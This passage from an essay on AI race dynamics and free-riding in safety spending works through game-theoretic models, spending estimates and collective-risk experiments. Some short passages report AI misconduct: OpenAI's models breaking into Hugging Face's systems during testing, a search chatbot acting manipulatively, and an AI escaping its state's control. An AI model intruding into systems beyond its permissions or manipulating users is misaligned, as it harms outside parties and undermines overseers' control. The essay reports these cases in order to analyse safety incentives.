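| | Disaster costs each side 40 | Disaster costs each side 400 |
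|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following above | 10 | 10 |
| Deploying is worthwhile in itself above | 20 | 110 |

A worse disaster widens the region from 10–20 to 10–110. If the AGI is worth 50 and a disaster is worth −400, the leader can expect 40 − 80 − 8 = −48, which is bad but still better than the −80 the follower can expect.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state that holds back from a first strike can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against attacking. With the numbers above, an attack would have to be worth more than 110 for a state to prefer it to peace. But a state that holds back its AGI is still in danger if its rival then deploys an equally dangerous one.

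The weak point in the comparison between leading and following is its assumption that someone is about to deploy. If both states waited, each would get 0, which is better than −48 or −80. Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing a race already under way from the situation that Abraham and colleagues describe, in which countries can still choose whether to start one. The two models agree on the essential point, since *c* also drops out of a country's decision once its rival is racing. The suicide region is best understood as an account of what happens after trust has gone, which leaves open whether fear can prevent a race.

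Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, a "warning shot", would fail to slow the race because the prize for winning would remain. The formulas don't imply this, because a warning shot could make both sides less confident that their systems are safe, and a lower π makes the prize less likely. If their estimate of π fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the threshold for leading would double from 10 to 20. An accident might also persuade each side that the other had become willing to wait.

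### Choosing how careful to be

So far, actors have had only two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each of *n* teams choose any level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

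A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a team finds a rival's safe win than its own. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all teams choose the same level of safety. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

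- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less likely to be safe. The loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n* and

*s* = μ/(*ne*)

with a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. If μ is 1, the results are:

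| Teams | Enmity | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

Doubling the number of teams reduces safety here as much as doubling their enmity. A team with more competitors is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it. A larger μ makes the race safer because differences in skill then matter more than anything a team could gain by cutting corners. With μ = 2, even four bitter rivals would choose a safety level of 0.5.

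Enmity measures fear as well as hostility. Suppose a team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −*D*. Only the relative distances between these values matter, so they can be rescaled to make the disaster 0 and the team's own win 1. A rival's win is then worth *D*/(1 + *D*), and enmity is

*e* = 1/(1 + *D*)

If a team values a rival's win halfway between its own win and a disaster (*D* = 1), enmity is 0.5. If the gap between the rival's win and the disaster is nine times the gap between the two wins (*D* = 9), enmity is 0.1, and four teams with μ = 1 would all choose complete safety. Teams that dislike each other as much as before can therefore become careful if they fear a disaster enough.

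This contradicts the two-country game, in which mutual racing can persist however much the countries fear disaster. The results differ because only the winner's precautions matter in this model. A team that raises its safety makes the outcome safer whenever it wins, even if all its rivals are reckless. Winning is also worth less when everyone is reckless, because it will probably lead to disaster. In practice, a developer's precautions do have some of this effect, but the developer may not be able to adjust them as finely as the model allows.

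### What rivals know about each other

In the calculation above, no team knew how capable it was. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone's capability is public, what matters is the gap between the top two teams. The leader can afford to be careful if it is far ahead, but not if the runner-up is close. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

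| μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the first row and less safe in the last, so openness about capabilities makes some races safer and others more dangerous.

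The results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a rule under which the leader is only more likely to win. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62 per cent when it is 5 and 88 per cent when it is 20. The earlier model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

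More decisive races are generally more dangerous because cutting corners is then more likely to be worthwhile. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. Below that, openness mostly helps because states that are far behind learn that racing is pointless. Races are still safest when no state knows even its own capability, but governments can hardly choose that condition.

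The race to build the atomic bomb became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the requirements were much clearer, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. The early space race shows how public knowledge can spur a close rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States sped up its own satellite programme, which had been a low priority, and launched a satellite four months later.

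Secrecy can also cause a rush. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles in the late 1950s, hoping that the United States would give way. American officials believed they were behind and built quickly, then discovered in 1961 that they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The cases also show more about how fast states worked than about how many precautions they dropped.

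Free-riding arises in the model when the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by testing a dangerous system before it drops out. The winner's precautions then count for a share γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. With two states, enmity of 1, μ = 1 and a fully decisive race in which neither state knows its capability, each chooses a safety level of γ/2. If only the winner's precautions count (γ = 1), safety is 0.5. If both states' precautions count equally (γ = 0.5), safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, because each state bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

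The extra danger from a second racing country gives each side a reason to stay out of the race. But if both are going to take part anyway, each has less reason to take its own precautions because it also depends on the other's precautions.

### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs *C*. The winner's own choice determines the danger. If it paused to make its system safe, there is no risk, and if it raced, the risk is 15 per cent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A further number, σ, represents uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build such a system. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give the following thresholds:

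| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | Pause if the rival pauses when *C* is above | Pause even if the rival races when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the states are in a race that neither will leave. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a coordination game. Above 8.9, each should pause regardless of what the other does.

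Pausing alone cuts a state's chance of beating a racing rival from 50 to 18 per cent. But if it does win, it wins safely, so the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to about 12. A state that fears catastrophe enough will accept the lower chance of winning in return for the lower risk. Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds because a sprint is then less likely to bring victory.

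When states are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Suppose that *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and the leading state has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both pause. If *C* is 2, the leader should pause even if its rival races, since it will probably win anyway. The other state should race even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". A leader's restraint can therefore encourage a reckless challenger, at least if the challenger is capable enough to have a real chance. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

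Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe this much, and cite expert statements, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, the creation of national AI safety institutes and polls. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The evidence of concern is good for the public but weaker for the officials who would have to give up a lead. Part of the evidence, the 2023 American order on sharing safety information, did not outlast a change of administration. Nobody has measured *C* for any government, so the thresholds are more useful for showing what would have to change than for predicting a pause.

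### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

States might also decide not to race because they have nothing to gain from it. Katzke and Futerman argue this in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the premises of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. On those premises, they argue, a racing state would face three dangers, any of which could destroy what it was trying to protect.

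The first danger is war. If an American system could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. The United States could avoid this risk if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. Hiding the project would be very difficult because of its size. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be extremely close and leave no time for caution. The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies stole the research, but keeping them out would give China more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

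A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Gradual progress would let other states keep up or intervene, so an AI could give one state a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast. Methods of control would also be most likely to fail during such fast growth, because researchers would have little time to replace those that stopped working. An AI able to defeat every other country's forces would be just as dangerous to its own country if it escaped.

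Even success could be harmful. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens as over foreign states. This would make a coup much easier, so a country that raced in secret to protect liberal democracy might lose it at home.

Because of these three dangers, *The Manhattan Trap* calls the race a trust dilemma. In its example, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race. If only one refrains, it should get 0 and the state that races should get 2. The paper prints these last two payoffs the other way round, but the game is a trust dilemma only if refraining alone is the worst outcome. With the corrected figures, a state should refrain if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to refrain.

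Another example in the paper shows why a state might still race. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI it built would escape control. If it does not build one, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. It will then choose to build the AI. But this comparison leaves out war. If building the AI also brought a separate risk of an equally bad war, and that risk was above about 11 per cent, the total risk from racing would exceed 20 per cent and the United States should hold back. It should also hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of China building the AI to below 10 per cent.

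In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage, a premise that *The Manhattan Trap* accepts. They also think racing would make nuclear war more likely and safety research less effective. They argue that the best reason for racing is to limit a rival's power, but that this is an equally good reason for cooperation or carefully designed deterrence, which would be less dangerous.

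Together, the two papers raise a problem for supporters of racing. If the winner's advantage would be overwhelming, rivals have a strong reason to stop the project by force, and if it would be modest, a state can accept coming second. However, if a rival cannot be persuaded to stop, the conclusion of *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in nobody's interest is too strong. The papers make a good case for trying to reach an agreement, but they do not show that states will refrain from racing without one.

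### Disagreement about danger and trust in one's own care

In most of these models, all sides see the same danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as one of the limitations of theirs. Suppose instead that in the two-country game, country 1 thinks *c* is 25 and country 2 thinks it is 10. Country 2 will race whatever country 1 does, since racing gets it 66 instead of 60 against a careful rival and 50 instead of 34 against a racing one. Country 1 would like both to be careful, but it can predict that country 2 will race. It therefore races too, and by its own estimate gets 35 instead of 19.

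Making country 1 more afraid would not change this. Mutual care becomes possible only if country 2's estimate rises above 16, so the side that worries less decides the outcome, as with a weakest-link good. Scientific evidence that convinces only the more cautious government would do little to prevent a race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when states can choose how careful to be. They assume that democracies see a disaster as a greater loss than autocracies do. A democracy then takes fewer precautions when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it has to respond to a rival that cuts corners. The assumption about autocracies is questionable, particularly for a disaster that would also kill the rulers, but the result applies to any two actors who differ in how much they fear a disaster.

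Actors may also agree about how terrible a disaster would be and each think that the other is more likely to cause it. In Tan's model, let π₁ be the probability that a state assigns to its own AI being safe and π₂ the probability that it assigns to its rival's. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading over following becomes

π₁*V* − *I* + *D*(π₁ − π₂)

The cost of a disaster no longer cancels out. Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value that a state sees in preventing a less careful rival from deploying first. Suppose a state thinks its own AI is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 70 per cent, and that deployment still costs 8. If a disaster would cost it 40, the premium is 4, and the state prefers to lead when AGI is worth more than 5, rather than more than 10. If a disaster would cost it 400, the premium is 40, and the state would rather deploy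 a worthless AGI than let its rival go first.

Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of AI company heads. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk founded xAI as a corrective to companies he considered misguided, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has presented American leadership as the alternative to authoritarian AI. These statements are weak evidence of motive, since a company that wanted only profit could say the same things. But sincere belief would be no safer than a profit motive, because two developers can each believe they are the more careful one. At least one must be wrong, yet both will be more eager to deploy first the more they fear a disaster.

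## How much safety work is left undone when each relies on others

In the race models, developers neglect safety because it slows them down. Safety work also takes money, staff and computing power, and a developer may prefer that others supply these even if it does not care about being first. In economists' standard model of this temptation, each actor chooses how much to contribute to a public good, knowing that everyone will benefit from the total.

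### The model of voluntary contributions

Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, sets out a simple version with two actors. If actor *i* contributes *gᵢ*, the total is *G* = *g*₁ + *g*₂, and the actor's payoff is

*uᵢ*(*G*) − *gᵢ*

The first term is the value that the actor places on the total. It rises with *G*, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The value to an actor of one more dollar's worth of the good is its marginal benefit, *uᵢ*′(*G*). An actor that considers only its own payoff keeps paying while its marginal benefit is above a dollar, and stops when

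*uᵢ*′(*G*) = 1

A dollar from either actor benefits both. The group therefore does best by continuing until the two marginal benefits together come to a dollar:

*u*₁′(*G*) + *u*₂′(*G*) = 1

This is the Samuelson condition, which the economist Paul Samuelson derived in 1954. Actors who decide separately stop spending too early, because each ignores how its spending benefits the other.

Actors also contribute less when others contribute more. An actor that would pay 10 if nobody else paid adds only 6 if others have already paid 4, and nothing if they have paid 12. Actors likewise cut their payments by the amount of any outside gift, so the total stays the same unless the gift is larger than what they would have paid together without it. *On the private provision of public goods* studies how far government spending "crowds out" private contributions in a more general model, where small transfers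 of wealth among the contributors also leave the total unchanged.

### An illustration with five developers

The following numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates. Five developers would each lose $100 billion in an AI disaster. If they spend a total of *X* billion dollars on safety, the risk of a disaster is *e*^(−*X*), where *e* is again the mathematical constant, so each extra billion removes 63 per cent of the remaining risk. Safety is a total-effort good here because the risk depends only on the developers' combined spending.

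One more dollar of spending reduces each developer's expected loss by 100*e*^(−*X*) dollars. A developer acting for itself stops when this equals 1:

100*e*^(−*X*) = 1, so *X* = ln 100 ≈ 4.6

The five spend about $4.6 billion between them and leave a risk of 1 per cent. If they decided jointly, they would count the savings to all five:

500*e*^(−*X*) = 1, so *X* = ln 500 ≈ 6.2

They would then spend $6.2 billion and leave a risk of 0.2 per cent.

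Suppose spending has reached $4.6 billion and one developer considers adding another $1 billion. This would cut the risk from 1 to about 0.37 per cent and save that developer $0.63 billion in expected losses, less than it would pay. The five developers together would save about $3.2 billion.

Now suppose that each developer would lose $200 billion. They would spend $5.3 billion if they acted separately, leaving a risk of 0.5 per cent, and $6.9 billion if they acted jointly, leaving 0.1 per cent. The larger potential loss halves both risks, but separate action still leaves five times as much risk as joint action. Counting both safety spending and expected losses, separate action costs the group $2.4 billion more than joint action, the same difference as with the smaller potential loss.

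The factor of five is the number of developers. A different formula for the risk would change the percentages, but the five would still stop spending when another dollar would bring them a combined five dollars' worth of protection. The model also doesn't determine who pays, because with equal stakes any division of the $4.6 billion is a Nash equilibrium, even one in which a single developer pays it all. Each developer therefore has a reason to hold back and hope that the others pay more.

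### Losses to outsiders and unequal stakes

An AI disaster would also harm people outside the five companies. If their losses came to $4,500 billion, the developers would still have no reason to spend more on safety, and the risk would remain at 1 per cent. If everyone's losses are counted, the best level of spending is ln 5,000, or about $8.5 billion, which leaves a risk of 0.02 per cent. Even perfect cooperation among the developers would leave a risk ten times as high.

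Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considered this question for a whole society. Suppose that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be worthwhile, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones examined, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States) was worthwhile, even with no weight given to the welfare of future generations.

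The developers' stakes may also differ. Suppose one would lose $200 billion and the other four $75 billion each, for the same combined loss of $500 billion. The smaller four would stop contributing once total spending reached $4.3 billion, while the large one would continue to $5.3 billion. Because the large developer will spend past the others' stopping point even if they contribute nothing, it ends up paying the full $5.3 billion.

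| Losses in a disaster | Total spending if each acts separately | Risk left | Best spending for all who would lose | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers lose $100bn each | $4.6bn | 1% | $6.2bn | 0.2% |
| Five developers lose $200bn each | $5.3bn | 0.5% | $6.9bn | 0.1% |
| One developer loses $200bn, four lose $75bn each | $5.3bn | 0.5% | $6.2bn | 0.2% |
| Five developers lose $100bn each, outsiders lose $4,500bn | $4.6bn | 1% | $8.5bn | 0.02% |

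Unequal stakes thus make the world safer than equal ones with the same total, at the expense of one company. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, used this reasoning to explain why large members of NATO carried more than their share of its costs. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 per cent, Belgium 3.7 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7 per cent, but it was fighting to keep its African colonies, which did not benefit the alliance. The simple model predicts that the smaller members would pay nothing, but they still paid something. One reason is that a country whose allies pay for its defence is in effect richer, and may spend part of the gain on more defence.

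Zeckhauser later found the same pattern in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to cut its output disproportionately to keep the price of oil high. OPEC is a closer parallel to pacing AI development, because its members contribute by holding back.

The largest AI companies have the most to lose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. A disaster could cost its owners far more than it would cost a start-up's owners. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might supply some safety by itself, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its technological lead. They warn that its uncoordinated decisions could still encourage others to race.

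The actor with the most at stake may also try to avoid paying. In the example with unequal stakes, suppose the large developer could commit in advance to paying nothing. The other four would then spend $4.3 billion and leave a risk of 1.3 per cent. The large developer would expect to lose $2.7 billion, compared with $6.3 billion in spending and expected losses when it pays for everything. It would prefer to pay only if each of the others had less than about $32 billion at stake. Varian shows that the temptation to make such a commitment is strongest when actors value the good about equally. The commitment has to be credible, however, and rivals might doubt it if they expected the large developer to start paying again once it saw how high the risk remained.

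Resentment can have a similar effect. Cullity describes a "sucker effect", in which people refuse to contribute because they dislike others free-riding on them, even when contributing would be worthwhile.

Extreme fear may weaken free-riding more than the illustration suggests. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that in an all-out war or a period of exceptional insecurity, a country might not cut its own defence effort when its allies increased theirs. Britain maintained or increased its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States was mobilising. Developers who feared AI this much would keep contributing to safety whatever their rivals did. But British forces also protected Britain in particular, so the example does not show that fear alone will sustain contributions to a purely public good.

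Varian found a way for two actors to reach the best joint level of spending without an outside authority. Each first names the share of the other's costs it will refund, and then both decide how much to contribute. If two developers each have $100 billion at stake, each will offer to refund half of what the other spends. A dollar of safety work then costs the developer doing it 50 cents, and their total spending rises from $4.6 billion to $5.3 billion, the best level for the pair. The scheme works only if each developer can see what the other has spent and trusts it to pay.

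### How free-riding differs from racing

A free-rider wants others to do the safety work, while a racer fears falling behind by doing it. Outside funding would cover the racer's safety expenses, but the racer would still fear losing time. A free-rider would still prefer others to pay for safety work even if it took no time.

For some kinds of work the two motives add up. Testing a model for another month protects everyone, costs money and gives rivals time to catch up. Suppose that in the original illustration each dollar of safety work also costs the developer a dollar in profits lost to its rivals. It now stops when

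100*e*^(−*X*) = 2

Total spending falls from $4.6 billion to $3.9 billion, and the risk rises from 1 to 2 per cent. The risk at the best joint level of spending is still 0.2 per cent, because the other four developers gain the profits that one loses, leaving the group's total unchanged. Free-riding multiplies the risk by five and racing doubles it, so together they make it ten times what the developers would choose jointly.

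The motives to free-ride and to race conflict when a developer needs a safety method before it can release a product. Free-riding would mean waiting for someone else to find the method, but a developer that waits would fall behind in the race, so it may fund the research itself.

A developer that fears its rivals' accidents has a reason to publish its safety methods, since the research is already paid for and publishing it would make rivals' systems safer. A developer racing its rivals may keep a method secret, because sharing it would save them time or because customers prefer the safer product. Competition can therefore increase the amount of safety research while reducing how much of it developers share.

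A remedy for free-riding on safety research may not reduce the competitive pressure to shorten testing, and vice versa. A pooled safety fund can pay for research that each developer would have left to others, but a developer that tests for longer still loses time. If all developers agree to a delay, none of them falls behind, but each may still leave the safety research to the others during the delay.

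### What developers spend on safety

Figures on safety spending are scarce and measure different things. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research that AI systems carried out themselves took about 12 per cent. This is one company's estimate for a single week. Safety research may also need less computing power than other work, so its share of the company's staff and budget could be higher than 6 per cent.

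Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. If the share for safety would rise, Anthropic is putting off some safety work it considers worthwhile until its rivals cooperate. Either free-riding or racing could explain the delay.

OpenAI put more resources into safety after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company paused some frontier training and introduced monitoring that increased its use of computing power by about 20 per cent. Anthropic saw no need to pause its own training.

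OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. As in the illustration, a developer that saw a greater danger contributed more. But the danger came from OpenAI's own models, and others could hold it responsible, so this is little evidence of its willingness to contribute to protection that mainly benefits others. Anthropic's decision doesn't prove that it was free-riding either, since it may have judged its own models to be less dangerous.

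Staff numbers have also grown from a low base. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that companies' investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside their spending on capabilities. If each of the 1,100 people in the 2025 estimate cost $1 million a year, the total would be $1.1 billion. This leaves out most of the computing power they use, but it is still far below the $300 billion that Jones's 1 per cent would mean for the United States.

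Safety work is also becoming harder. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that faster development and rising computing costs are putting pressure on the researchers who test frontier models, just as the models' capabilities become harder to measure. The amount of safety work left undone could therefore grow even if spending on it increases.

None of these figures isolates free-riding, because a developer with no rivals might also spend much more on building AI than on making it safe, and more funding may not yet be able to solve some safety problems. Better evidence would show how a company's safety spending changes when its rivals spend more on safety. A company that cuts its own spending in response is free-riding, while one that increases it may have been holding back only because it feared falling behind.

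### What developers publish, withhold and copy

Published research is a poor guide to how much safety work a company does. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, tried to estimate safety's share of AI companies' research from public sources, but a commenter objected that frontier developers rarely publish research that would make frontier models more capable. Safety can therefore make up a large share of a company's publications even when it is a small share of its work. This pattern fits the difference between public and private goods, since developers keep the results that give them an advantage and share the others more willingly.

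Some safety practices do spread from one developer to another. In September 2026 Anthropic announced plans to embed independent evaluators within the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or both may have been responding to the same pressure from staff, governments and the public.

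Copying another developer's safety methods is good for safety. Free-riding does harm when each developer expects to copy someone else's work, so nobody does it. A company that wants others to adopt its methods also has to persuade them. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* describes a letter in which Shaya Zarkesh told former colleagues that Anthropic's example might have little effect on its competitors without trust, communication and shared standards.

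### Who pays for safety data

Developers can also make models safer with better training data, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, which they can use to train it to avoid harmful ones. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, argue that developers have an incentive to free-ride on the production of such data. They define safe AI as AI that people can steer and that prevents clear misuse, and call it a public good. A developer that spends longer collecting safety data bears the cost and may lose customers to one that collects less.

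Their example is Microsoft, the first major company to put a chatbot into its search engine. The chatbot behaved aggressively and manipulatively. This is better evidence of racing than of free-riding, because Microsoft gained its advantage by reaching the market early, not by using a rival's data. Safety data also become a public good only once somebody publishes them. Until then, a company can keep its ratings to itself, although other people still benefit if its model becomes less dangerous.

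Chan and colleagues propose a public data trust, a national body that would collect training data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would also support the collection of safety data and make it free for anyone to use. This would spare developers a large expense and let outsiders check the data for problems.

Developers already have a commercial reason to collect some of these data, because human ratings make models more helpful as well as less harmful. The paper also cites research in which adding AI ratings gave better results than human ratings alone, so AI ratings may reduce the cost of collecting data. The argument for public funding is therefore strongest for data that would prevent harm without improving a product, such as detailed records of near misses.

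### Which safety work brings private rewards

Chan and colleagues concede that their argument depends on how consumers react to safety. If customers will pay more for a safer product, the developer recovers part of the cost. Suppose that in the original illustration each dollar of safety work brings a developer 80 cents in extra sales, lower insurance premiums and lawsuits avoided. The work now costs it only 20 cents per dollar, so it stops when

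100*e*^(−*X*) = 0.2

Total spending reaches $6.2 billion, the best level for the developers jointly, without any agreement between them. If outsiders would also lose $4.5 trillion, the private reward has to be 98 cents per dollar for spending to reach the best level for everyone.

Mancur Olson proposed rewarding only those who contribute as a general solution to free-riding. In Cullity's example, a trade union offers its members discounted insurance, so workers gain from joining even though they would benefit from the union's negotiations if they didn't. The discount works only if it is large enough and workers notice it.

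AI companies do respond to rewards of this kind, as they did when they adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic's growth also shows that a company can succeed commercially while warning about the dangers of AI. Nolan describes it as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. But its customers may be paying for capable models rather than for its caution.

Chan and colleagues write that a certificate will change companies' behaviour only if consumers can tell which companies have it, some of them care, and those who care have enough buying power to cover the extra cost. Their certificate was for using the trust's data, but the same conditions apply to safety. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, although published reports from embedded assessors could help. Getting buyers to care is a harder problem when the victims are other people. Chan and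 colleagues think consumers may keep using a product that enables misuse because it remains useful to them.

Courts and insurers can make a developer consider harm to people who are not its customers. A court can order it to compensate a victim, and an insurer can charge it more if its precautions are poor. Both need to connect the harm to a particular company, and insurers also need some basis for estimating how often it will happen. These conditions hold for some kinds of safety work much more than for others:

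| Safety work | Who rewards the developer | How much free-riding is likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Making answers reliable and protecting customers' data | Customers | Little |
| Preventing a product from injuring its users | Customers, courts and insurers | Little, if users can prove the cause |
| Preventing customers from harming others | Courts and insurers | Much, if victims cannot trace the harm |
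| Preventing a disaster that costs more than the company is worth | Owners and insurers, for part of the loss | Most |
| Research on controlling future systems | Future customers, if the method also improves products | Most, if it does not |
| Sharing methods and reports of incidents with rivals | Few people directly | Most |

The private rewards for safety work are strongest when it prevents frequent, visible failures in products people already use, and weaker when it prevents dangers that arise inside a company before there is a product to sell. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, before customers could have compared them with a safer alternative.

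## What experiments show about groups facing a shared catastrophe

Experimenters can put people in a simpler version of AI developers' position and observe how they respond when others do more or less, whereas spending figures do not show how developers would respond. In these games, each player receives real money, the whole group faces the threat of a loss, and each player decides how much to pay to prevent it. Most of the games were designed with climate change in mind, but they also test the more general claim that a shared threat makes people contribute.

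### A known target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, divided students into 30 groups of six. Each player received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they faced a known risk of losing everything they had left. The risk was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the rest.

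An equal share of the target was €20 per player, or €2 a round.

| Risk of loss if the target is missed | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Greater danger produced more cooperation. The failures at 10 per cent risk are not evidence of free-riding, because those groups were better off keeping their money and taking the risk. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying. If the other five players each pay €20, a sixth who pays nothing leaves the fund at €100, short of the target, and can expect to keep €4 instead of €20. Paying is in that player's own interest, yet half the groups missed the target.

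The game is a coordination game, since nobody gains by paying if the others pay nothing. Players who wait to see what others will do can miss the target even if all of them want to reach it. A group that contributed nothing in the first five rounds could reach €120 only if all six players paid the maximum in every remaining round.

### An uncertain threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when players don't know exactly how much they must contribute to avoid a shared loss. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

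In one version the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150, only after the students had made their choices. A group could buy at most 100 cheap chips, so it also needed expensive ones to be safe.

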